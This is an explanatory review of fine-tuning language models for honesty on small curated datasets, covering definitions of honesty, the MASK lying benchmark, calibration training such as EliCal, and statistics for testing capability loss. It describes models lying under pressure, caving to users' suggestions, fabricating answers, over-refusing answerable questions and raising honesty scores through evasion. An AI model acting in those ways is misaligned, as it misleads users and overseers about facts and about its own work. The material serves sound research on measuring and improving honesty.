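# Fine-tuning language models for honesty with small curated datasets: what it changes and what it costs

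## What honesty means here and why a small dataset might change it

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it again to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Fine-tuning for honesty adds a much shorter round, in which developers train the finished model on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of honest answers. They hope that the model's answers will then reflect its beliefs and its confidence in them, even on questions the examples did not cover. Whether this works depends partly on how honesty is defined, and researchers use the word for at least four different behaviours.

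### Four behaviours with one name

A trivia question can illustrate all of them: which dwarf is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*? Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) use it in *Alignment for Honesty* to explain their training method. In their example, a model answers ten times and gives the correct answer, Gimli, three times. One of its wrong answers is Thorin Oakenshield, who is from *The Hobbit*.

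A model with calibrated confidence would say that the dwarf is Gimli but that it is only about 30% sure. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. Of the answers the model gives with 30% confidence, about 30% should be right. Abstention is a blunter response to the same uncertainty, in which the model says that it does not know.

The other two behaviours need a model with a settled answer, so suppose one that names Gimli every time. A user replies, without evidence, that it was surely Thorin. Switching to Thorin would be sycophancy, so a model that resists sycophancy keeps its answer. Now suppose a shop has printed Thorin's name on its *Lord of the Rings* posters and instructs the model to assure buyers that the posters are correct. A model that does not assert what it believes is false will not do this.

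Talk of what a model "believes" needs a working definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a neutral question, with no pressure on it, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A lie is then a statement that differs from this belief and that aims to make someone accept it as true. This leaves open whether models believe anything in the human sense. It does make it possible to separate being honest from being right:

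| The model holds | The model says | Correct? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gimli | Gimli | yes | yes |
| Thorin | Thorin | no | yes |
| Thorin | Gimli, because the user suggested it | yes | no |
| Gimli | Thorin, because the shop wants it | no | no |

The model in the second row is honest but wrong. The model in the third row is dishonest, though its statement is true by accident. Ren and colleagues score accuracy on the model's belief rather than its statement, so the model in the fourth row is accurate but dishonest under their scoring.

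Definitions of honesty differ, which matters when comparing results. Yang and colleagues count a model as honest when it correctly answers questions it knows and declines those it does not, so fabricating an answer to an unknown question is a failure of honesty. Ren and colleagues do not count the same fabrication as a lie if the model has no stable belief that it contradicts. A fine-tuned model could therefore improve a great deal under one definition and not at all under the other.

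### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on such examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a target response y. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss −log p(y | x). In practice, this makes each token of the target more probable given the tokens before it.

No term in that loss refers to what the model holds to be true, so whether a training example is honest depends on the model being trained. If a model always answers "Thorin", training it on the target "Gimli" teaches it a fact at best, and at worst teaches it to assert things it has no grounds for. Training on "I don't know" teaches a model that knows the answer to deny knowing it. Yang and colleagues address this by first sampling ten answers from the model and then writing the target to match. If nine are correct, the target gives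 the model's confidence as about 90%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) states the requirement more generally, calling a training example "knowledge-aligned" only if the base model already knows every claim in it. It treats all other examples as pressure towards unsupported claims.

SFT can update every weight, or it can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, which include the sizes at issue here. However, it compared log loss, not sampled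 answers, so it does not establish that the two methods produce equally honest models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

The source of the target responses also matters. Off-policy data are responses written by people or another model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the usual case, a curated set of labelled examples, often from a stronger "teacher". On-policy data are responses that the model itself produced, which the developer may then filter. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the term more strictly and counts a fixed set of the model's own responses as off-policy, because the weights change during training while the set stays the same. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) substantially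 reduced forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, by having the model generate fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data. For honesty, on-policy data have another advantage, which is that the model can already produce such responses on its own. But it may not know that what they say is true, since its own responses include fabrications.

### The case for expecting success

The optimistic view goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most came from question-and-answer forums, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared the responses of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4, then the strongest model available, in 43% of cases, and tended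 to prefer it to a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

This led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. In supporting experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the training data up to sixteenfold did not improve the responses, while filtering 2,000 examples for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. In another experiment, adding 30 dialogues to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent conversational turns from 45.2% to 76.1%.

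The argument for honesty is that a model already distinguishes internally between what it knows and what it doesn't, so a small dataset need only connect this distinction to words. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for the first part in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, its honesty fell sharply and it began to make up answers to unanswerable questions. They then trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and these classifiers still worked on the fine-tuned model. Retraining the model on examples that decline unknown questions restored much of its honesty after only 60 gradient steps.

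This is the best reason to expect that a small honesty dataset can work. However, the model's developer had already trained it to admit ignorance, and the 60 steps restored that habit after the question-answering data had suppressed it. The result doesn't show whether so little training can create the habit in a model that never had it.

A related result suggests that training on examples of good behaviour can improve behaviour in situations the examples don't cover. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model that had been trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on responses that followed a written set of ethical principles. The training data left out whole categories of safety question, and the model improved on those categories too. The study measured the rate of harmful responses, so it supports transfer in general but provides little evidence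 about calibration or sycophancy.

### How far the superficial alignment hypothesis holds

LIMA measured which response people preferred but did not measure honesty. One of its published outputs shows why the difference matters. The model's answer to a question about a neighbour's barking dog is fluent and in the right format, but it opens with a false claim of having used Benadryl on dogs before.

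Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured the gap between style and substance in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on the mathematics test and the other scored 46.5%, but GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's own grading prompt, preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time. As they added task examples, formatting errors mostly disappeared by 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

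In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is style. They changed only the last layer of a base model, which turns its internal state into a choice of token, so that its outputs imitated those of the fully post-trained version. This recovered all the gains in safety, but on average only 58% of those in mathematics and 78% of those on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, it recovered nearly all the gains for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two thirds for the 13-billion-parameter one. TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to honesty, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it mostly measures accuracy.

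In the most recent test, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis by making it precise. They ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a LoRA adapter. If a short program suffices, the model already contained most of what the task requires. They found that 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, where none of the unadapted pretrained models had passed 29.6%. On this account, the earlier critics were right that a few examples do not bring a model to its best score, but this does not refute the hypothesis, which requires only that a short program reach a high score. The last-layer method produced neither short programs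 nor high scores in their comparison, so the 58% above may understate how much is easy to draw out.

This defence is weaker than it looks for someone planning an honesty dataset. The program length doesn't count the work of finding the program, which can take a long search over much more training data, so a 545-byte adaptation does not mean that 545 bytes of handwritten examples would produce it. The tasks were also mathematics, translation and instruction following, where answers are scored by the same standard for every model, whereas the honest answer to a question depends on what that model has learned.

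### The case against

A small dataset may teach a model only a phrase. "I'm not certain" is a format, and models pick up formats within the first hundred examples. In the retraining results of Shi and colleagues, training the damaged model to decline unknown questions mostly made it refuse more of everything when tested on questions about things that do not exist. The gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 13.78 points to 8.94, even though its F1 score for spotting the unanswerable ones rose from 35.46 to 68.28. (F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions it catches with the share of its refusals that are justified.) A model that refuses every question has an F1 of 66.7 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

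The model may also fail to apply what it learned to other types of question. In the same experiment, the gap grew from 17.10 points to 32.49 on a set of altered real-world search questions, so the same round of training improved the model's judgement on one kind of question and worsened it on another. LIMA showed a similar weakness in conversation. Before Zhou and colleagues added the 30 dialogues, the model lost track of the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 conversations. An honesty dataset made of single questions has no examples of users pushing back, so there is little reason to assume that it prepares a model for them.

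Retraining can also do damage elsewhere. The retrained model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 27.05%. Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 49 fine-tuning files from research on this effect, including 41 that earlier work reported to cause it. The files cover subjects such as sycophancy and hallucination. They teach bad behaviour on purpose, which a careful honesty set does not, but an honesty set contains some of the same material by mistake if its targets contradict what the model has learned. A small dataset is attractive because its effects spread beyond its examples, and the effects of these mistakes would spread too.

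### What "reliably" and "without degrading" would have to mean

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues measure the effects of training as gain and drop. Gain is the model's score on the target task after training minus its score before. Drop is the average fall in score across a set of other tasks. For honesty, the gain must be measured separately for each of the four behaviours, because a model can learn to abstain without becoming less sycophantic.

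"Reliably" then means that the gain appears on kinds of questions and situations absent from the training data, and that it recurs when the developer repeats the training with a different random seed or on a different model. The gain must also exceed that of a control fine-tune, which is the same training applied to data not designed for honesty. The best controls keep the prompts and change only the responses, which 30 of the 41 misalignment datasets allow. The comparison should also include a well-written prompt, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that prompts make the shortest effective programs, and the dataset adds nothing if asking the model to be honest works equally well.

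"Without degrading" means that both the drop in performance and over-refusal (declining questions the model could have answered) stay within a margin. The developer has to check each task as well as the average, because a 20-point loss on one task in ten, with no change on the others, lowers the average by only 2 points. The developer also has to set the margin before training, since the same result can pass or fail depending on the limit. Shi and colleagues' retrained model lost 3.6 points of accuracy, which would fail under a two-point limit but pass under a five-point one.

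## Setting the tests and comparisons before training

To enforce a limit on capability loss, a developer needs a test that can detect a loss of that size, and a claimed gain in honesty needs a test too. The developer should choose both before training, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick tests that the new model passes. Ordinary accuracy tests measure honesty poorly because they put the model under no pressure to lie and usually give an honest "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Accuracy and honesty can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but makes up factual claims slightly more often.

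### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, checks whether a model's statements contradict its own beliefs, so it has to obtain both. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each also has a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The evaluator sends this prompt once and keeps the response. To find the belief, the evaluator separately asks a neutral question about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts adds two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model has no stable belief about that fact.

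A second language model, the judge, then reads each response and records which answer it commits to. A vague response ("some people say") commits to none. A program compares the recorded answer with the model's recorded belief and marks the example as honest if they match, as a lie if they differ, and as neither if the response commits to no answer or the model had no stable belief. The true answer affects only the accuracy score.

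To check the procedure, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated result agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up question that removed the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. Roughly one label in seven is therefore disputable, which is acceptable for comparing two models over many examples but not for deciding whether a particular response was a lie.

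The main finding was that more knowledgeable models don't lie less. Ten prominent models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In a post about the paper, Ren and colleagues add that other versions of the honesty score give weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. They attribute the differences between models mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning, which is encouraging for anyone planning an honesty dataset.

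### Scores of newer models

Several recent models lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) puts Opus 4.7 at 91.7%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives lower scores for two other models, about 45% for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews an independent test of seven newer models. Most of them fit the original pattern, but two are much more honest than expected from their training compute.

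These figures show what is possible, but they make a poor baseline for a fine-tuning study because evaluators do not all run the same test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used the original set of 1,000 public questions. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but on a regraded version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. Scores also depend on a model's settings. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses the 500 unpublished examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% normally and 82.1% when it reasons at length before answering. A developer who turned on extended reasoning only for the test after training could mistake the difference for an effect of training.

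An open model that a developer might fine-tune can start much lower than the best commercial models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scores 51.9% on the same leaderboard. A score that low leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it could also rise a lot for reasons other than greater honesty.

### How the honesty score can rise without more honesty

The headline MASK score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Evasions and missing beliefs therefore count towards the score, and a model that refused every request would score 100%. Scale Labs reports that these two categories make up about 25–35% of responses.

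This matters a great deal for honesty training, much of which teaches models to say "I don't know". Suppose a model is honest in 300 of 1,000 examples, lies in 450 and is evasive or has no stable belief in the other 250. Its score, the share of examples without a lie, is 55%. After training, it is honest in 240 examples, lies in 360 and is evasive or has no stable belief in 400. The score has risen to 64%, but among the examples where the model has a belief and makes a clear statement, it lies in 60%, the same as before. The developer should report all three shares, or add a normalised score like the one in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which leaves out examples where the model's belief is unclear.

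The test can also miss deception, because it checks only one fact per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often respond to the pressure by lying about something else. When a language model judged the whole conversation instead, it frequently found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this matters less when comparing models, since differences between them will probably still show. That reasoning is weaker for a before-and-after comparison if the honesty data resemble MASK, because the training could teach a model to state the tested fact correctly while misleading the reader about the rest. Reading a sample of full responses from both models is an easy way to check for this.

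The judge and the code should stay the same throughout. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) replaced the original GPT-4o judge with GPT-5 mini to save money, which is reasonable within one study but makes its scores harder to compare with those of others. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions that a public implementation of MASK for a time used a stricter check for stable beliefs than the MASK paper describes, and a stricter check finds fewer beliefs and therefore fewer lies.

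### Why accuracy can mistake abstention for capability loss

Capability tests have the opposite problem, since they penalise the model for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses when unsure gets a better score than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this grading.

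They propose to charge for errors. The question states a required confidence t, between 0 and 1, and the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for an error. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

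An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Before training, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. After training, it gets 650 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 150. Its accuracy has fallen by 5 points, from 70% to 65%. The new scoring gives a different picture:

| Confidence required (t) | Cost of an error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 650 |
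| 1/3 | 0.5 | 550 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 450 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −200 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2,000 | −1,150 |

The trained model scores higher at every threshold above one third. Since the threshold determines which model scores higher, the developer has to set it before seeing any answers, based on how much an error would harm the intended users. The developer should also compare the scores with zero, the score for abstaining on every question. At t = 0.75, the trained model scores only 50 points above that useless policy, and at t = 0.9 both models score below it.

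Two different changes could explain the 50 lost correct answers, and both produce the same totals and therefore the same scores at every threshold. The model may now abstain on 50 questions it used to get right and 100 it used to get wrong, which is some over-refusal but no loss of knowledge. Or all 150 abstentions may have replaced wrong answers, while 50 answers that used to be right are now wrong. In that case there is no over-refusal, but the model has lost some of its ability.

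To tell them apart, the developer can compare the two models question by question and then ask the trained model to guess wherever it abstained. Kalai and colleagues suggest a suitable prompt for a threshold of zero, which tells the model to give its best guess as if it were taking an exam. If it guesses as well as it did before training, its accuracy returns to 70% in the first story and stays at 65% in the second. Measures of abstention, such as prudence and over-conservativeness scores, also need this comparison with what the model could answer before training.

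### The comparisons a sound study needs

The baseline is the untrained model, which the developer should test again under the same conditions rather than copy its score from elsewhere. The developer should also test the untrained model with an instruction to be honest, since adding one takes almost no effort. Ren and colleagues added a sentence asking for honest and truthful responses to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This raised the MASK score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. They also trained LoRA adapters to push the models' internal activations towards those that an honesty prompt produces, which raised the smaller model's score by 6.6 points and the larger model's by 13.1. A comparison with the untrained model alone would make training look useful in both cases, but would miss that the added sentence raised the smaller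 model's score by nearly twice as much as training did.

The same applies to abstention. If the test questions state a confidence threshold and the penalty for an error, that text is itself an honesty prompt and may cause the untrained model to start abstaining. The trained and untrained models should therefore both receive it.

A control fine-tune addresses a different objection, that any further training might have produced the same change. There are two good reasons to suspect this with MASK. First, much of its pressure comes through system prompts that give the model a role or a goal. Fine-tuning on almost anything could make the model worse at following such prompts, and it would then lie less because it had become less obedient. Second, according to Scale Labs, the pressure prompts were written against seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Prompts that worked on one set of weights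 may work less well after any change to those weights.

If the untrained model scores 55%, the control 62% and the honesty-trained model 70%, only 8 of the 15 points gained can be attributed to the content of the honesty data. The control also helps explain losses in other abilities. If it loses 3 points of mathematics accuracy and the honesty-trained model loses 3.5, rewriting the honesty examples will recover little, and the developer should look at the learning rate or the number of training steps instead.

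A fair control uses the same prompts, number of examples and training settings as the honesty training, with responses of about the same length and from the same kind of source. If a stronger model wrote the honest answers, it should also write the control answers. Training a model on its own ordinary responses barely changes it, so using those responses would make the control look better than it should. General instruction data such as Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers, are easier to obtain, and a developer can draw a sample of the right size. But the prompts would then differ as well as the responses, so a difference in results could come from the subject matter.

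The developer also needs test questions unlike the training data. With MASK, a developer can train on situations resembling some of its six scenario types and report scores on the others separately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes without changing its weights. The paper's best method raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, but this total hides differences between scenario types. The gains were largest where the model misstated known facts or facts given in the prompt, and more modest on scenarios further from the ones used to develop the method, such as those involving statistics. The result also makes steering a useful comparison for fine-tuning.

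### Repeating the training

The outcome of a training run depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. A random seed fixes these choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Training on a small dataset takes few steps, which leaves little room for these differences to average out.

Suppose a developer trains three honesty models and three controls, and the honesty models lead their controls by 12, 6 and 3 points. The average gain is 7 points, but with only three pairs that vary this much, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 18, so the data are compatible with no gain. With the same average and spread over five pairs, the interval runs from about 1 to 13. Adding test questions can't substitute for training more pairs with new seeds, because more questions only measure the same models more precisely. If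 the budget allows only one run, the developer can still say whether that model is good enough to release, but not whether the dataset reliably works.

### How many questions a capability test needs

The questions in a test are also a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.45 points at 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions. If two equally capable models each answer their own set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.05 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, so their scores can differ by 4 points through chance alone, which is too much variation for researchers to enforce a two-point limit with this test.

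Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because only the questions where the result changes add noise. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 questions change, with 50 going from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is then √100/1,000, or 1 point, and the margin is about 2 points. A margin of 1 point takes about 3,800 questions with this paired design and about 16,000 per model without it. The 10% is an assumption, and the developer should count the real changes after testing. Running the untrained model twice gives an early idea of how many to expect, since a model that samples its answers will change some of them without any training.

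### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Studies of fine-tuning often claim no capability loss because the difference in test scores was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, since almost any loss can be non-significant if the test is small enough. Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions before and after fine-tuning, and 13 answers go from right to wrong while 7 go from wrong to right. Its score falls by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 1.4 points to a loss of about 7.4. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a 7-point loss, which few developers would accept.

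In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets a tolerance in advance, say a loss of 2 points, and the model passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss falls within it. The developer therefore has to show that any loss is acceptably small, instead of assuming so unless a test detects one. The 200-question result fails because a loss of 7.4 points remains plausible. It doesn't show that the model has lost more than 2 points either, so the result is inconclusive and the developer needs a larger test. A large enough test might find a loss of half a point that is statistically significant but still well within the tolerance.

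Testing whether a loss stays within a two-point tolerance takes more questions than one might expect. With 1,000 paired questions and 10% of answers changing, the margin of error is already 1.96 points, so the model passes only if it shows essentially no net loss. A model that had truly lost nothing would fail about half the time by chance. With 4,000 questions the margin is just under 1 point, and the same model would pass about 98% of the time. A developer who has only 1,000 questions should either accept a wider tolerance or admit that the test can't reliably show whether the loss is within two points.

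The plan should also say how to score outputs that the grader can't parse. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* left out one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B because the model had trouble producing outputs in the format a benchmark required. In a test of capability loss, excluding such outputs would remove some of the clearest evidence of damage, so the developer should count them as errors and report their number.

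## Training calibrated confidence from about a thousand graded answers

Calibrated confidence is the easiest of the four behaviours to build training data for. The model answers questions whose correct answers are known, and grading its answers shows how confident it should have been. The developer doesn't have to write honest answers or invent situations that tempt a model to lie. Measuring calibration after training is harder, because there are three common measures and a model can do well on one while failing another.

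### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by their stated confidence, usually ten bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. With n_b of the N answers in bin b, it is the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the confidence in an answer and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. It does not use bins. For both measures, lower is better.

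AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Take a model that answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to the other five, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The squared errors add up to 2.25, which makes the Brier score 0.225. Six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The table shows what happens if the answers stay the same and only the confidence changes:

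| Confidence in the first five | Confidence in the other five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the same in the top three rows because it depends only on the order of the answers. A model that is almost certain of everything can therefore have the same AUROC as a perfectly calibrated one. In the bottom row, six of the ten answers are right, so giving 60% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking, but it doesn't show which of them a model has. A claim that training improved a model's confidence needs at least ECE and AUROC to support it.

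### Sample, grade, train

In the basic procedure, the developer has the model answer a set of questions, grades each answer against a known correct one, and trains the model to predict the grade. R-Tuning uses similar grading to teach a model to abstain, but here the model still answers, and the grade is the training target for its confidence.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that about a thousand graded answers can be enough to train a model to give calibrated confidence. They used six models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The questions came from 16 existing datasets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. They then trained LoRA adapters on text containing the question, the model's answer and a multiple-choice question about whether the answer was correct. The adapted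 model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes".

The full training set had about 20,000 graded examples, and the smallest subset had 200. On an open-ended version of MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, training on about 1,000 examples gave better confidence estimates than either asking the untrained model whether its answer was true or checking how many of ten sampled answers agreed. Training on 1,000 examples worked nearly as well as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The confidence estimates also remained good on subjects nearly absent from the training data, such as economics and sociology.

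The training needed a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, which reduced average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC barely changed, rising from 70.2% to 71.6%, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would have missed most of the problem with leaving the penalty out.

The grader is another source of error. On five MMLU subjects, Kapoor and colleagues compared automatic grades with their own. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 8.7 percentage points on average, GPT-4's by 4.5, and a simple search for the correct answer within the response by 16.8. If a grader overestimates accuracy by nine points, training on its grades teaches the model to be overconfident by about nine points. This error won't show up in the ECE if the same grader marks the test, so the developer should check a sample of grades by hand before training.

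It's also unclear how much this training relies on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with other incorrect ones but kept the original grades, the model could learn only which questions tend to be answered incorrectly. It still did surprisingly well, though much worse than with the real answers. Mistral 7B was also better at predicting Llama 2 7B's errors than Llama 2 7B was. An estimate that another model can produce equally well may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than how sure the model itself is. That distinction doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but it matters for honesty, which as defined here includes the model saying how sure it is.

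In another early study, *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained Gemini 1.0 models to express their confidence in words. They asked the models whether their own answers were true and took the probability of "true" as the raw confidence. They corrected these probabilities using a separate set of graded questions, 2,000 for TriviaQA and 1,000 for AmbigQA. Using a table based on a survey of how people interpret probability words, they converted each probability into a phrase, such as "probably" for 63–74% and "unlikely" for 18–39%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on their own answers with these phrases added. The fine-tuning sets had 3,969 to 12,556 examples, several times the number of graded questions.

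The resulting phrases were well calibrated on held-out questions from the same datasets. Putting the phrase after the answer worked better than before or inside it. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest this is because a model writes from left to right, so an opening "I doubt" can influence the answer but a phrase at the end can't. The method depends on the model's self-assessment being roughly right to begin with. That self-assessment was poor on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, even after correction, and the researchers left that dataset out of the training.

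### EliCal: few labels, many questions

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how many graded answers a model needs. Ni, Bi and colleagues argue that training on correctness labels teaches a model both to express confidence and to match that confidence to its real accuracy. Their method, EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), teaches the first skill without labels and uses labels only for the second.

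The substitute for labels is self-consistency, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with its main answer. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but won't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently. A model that wrongly names Thorin every time has a self-consistency of 100%.

To test the method, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench from ten existing sets of factual questions. Five of these provide 567,647 training questions and 37,904 test questions. The other five are not used in training and provide another 32,805 test questions. For every question, the model under study gives one main answer and 20 sampled ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judges whether the sampled answers agree with the main one and whether each answer is correct.

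In stage one, the researchers add LoRA adapters and a confidence head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a single number. They train both to predict self-consistency on all the training questions, minimising the squared error. The trained head can then estimate self-consistency in one pass, before the model writes anything, instead of by sampling answers.

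In stage two, they continue training the same adapters and head on 1,000 of the questions, each labeled with a known answer. The target is now correctness, measured as the share of the model's 20 sampled answers that match the known answer. A machine therefore grades about 20,000 answers to produce targets for the 1,000 labeled questions.

The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a scale where 50 is chance. "Labels only" means training new adapters and a new head on the correctness labels, without stage one.

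| Method | Correctness labels | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency from 20 samples | none | 73.62 | 70.20 |
| Stage one only | none | 71.19 | 69.66 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 73.41 | 77.32 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 84.36 | 84.47 |
| Labels only | all (over 560,000) | 86.20 | 85.75 |
| EliCal | all (over 560,000) | 86.49 | 85.83 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal's AUROC comes within two points of what training on every label achieves. Ni and colleagues describe this as about 98% of the best performance. Improvement over chance is a fairer measure, because chance gives an AUROC of 50. By that measure, EliCal achieves 95% of the possible improvement on the familiar datasets, compared with 65% for training on 1,000 labels alone.

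The method needs few labels, but stage one uses more than 560,000 questions with 20 sampled answers each, or over 11 million answers. That is far more than the ten thousand examples that count as a small dataset here. For a developer with only 1,000 graded questions, the relevant results are in the "labels only" row, and on the familiar datasets they are no better than those from sampling 20 answers from the untrained model. With only two samples per question in stage one, EliCal's average was 84.41, about the same as with 20. Stage one also improved as the number of questions grew, with diminishing returns.

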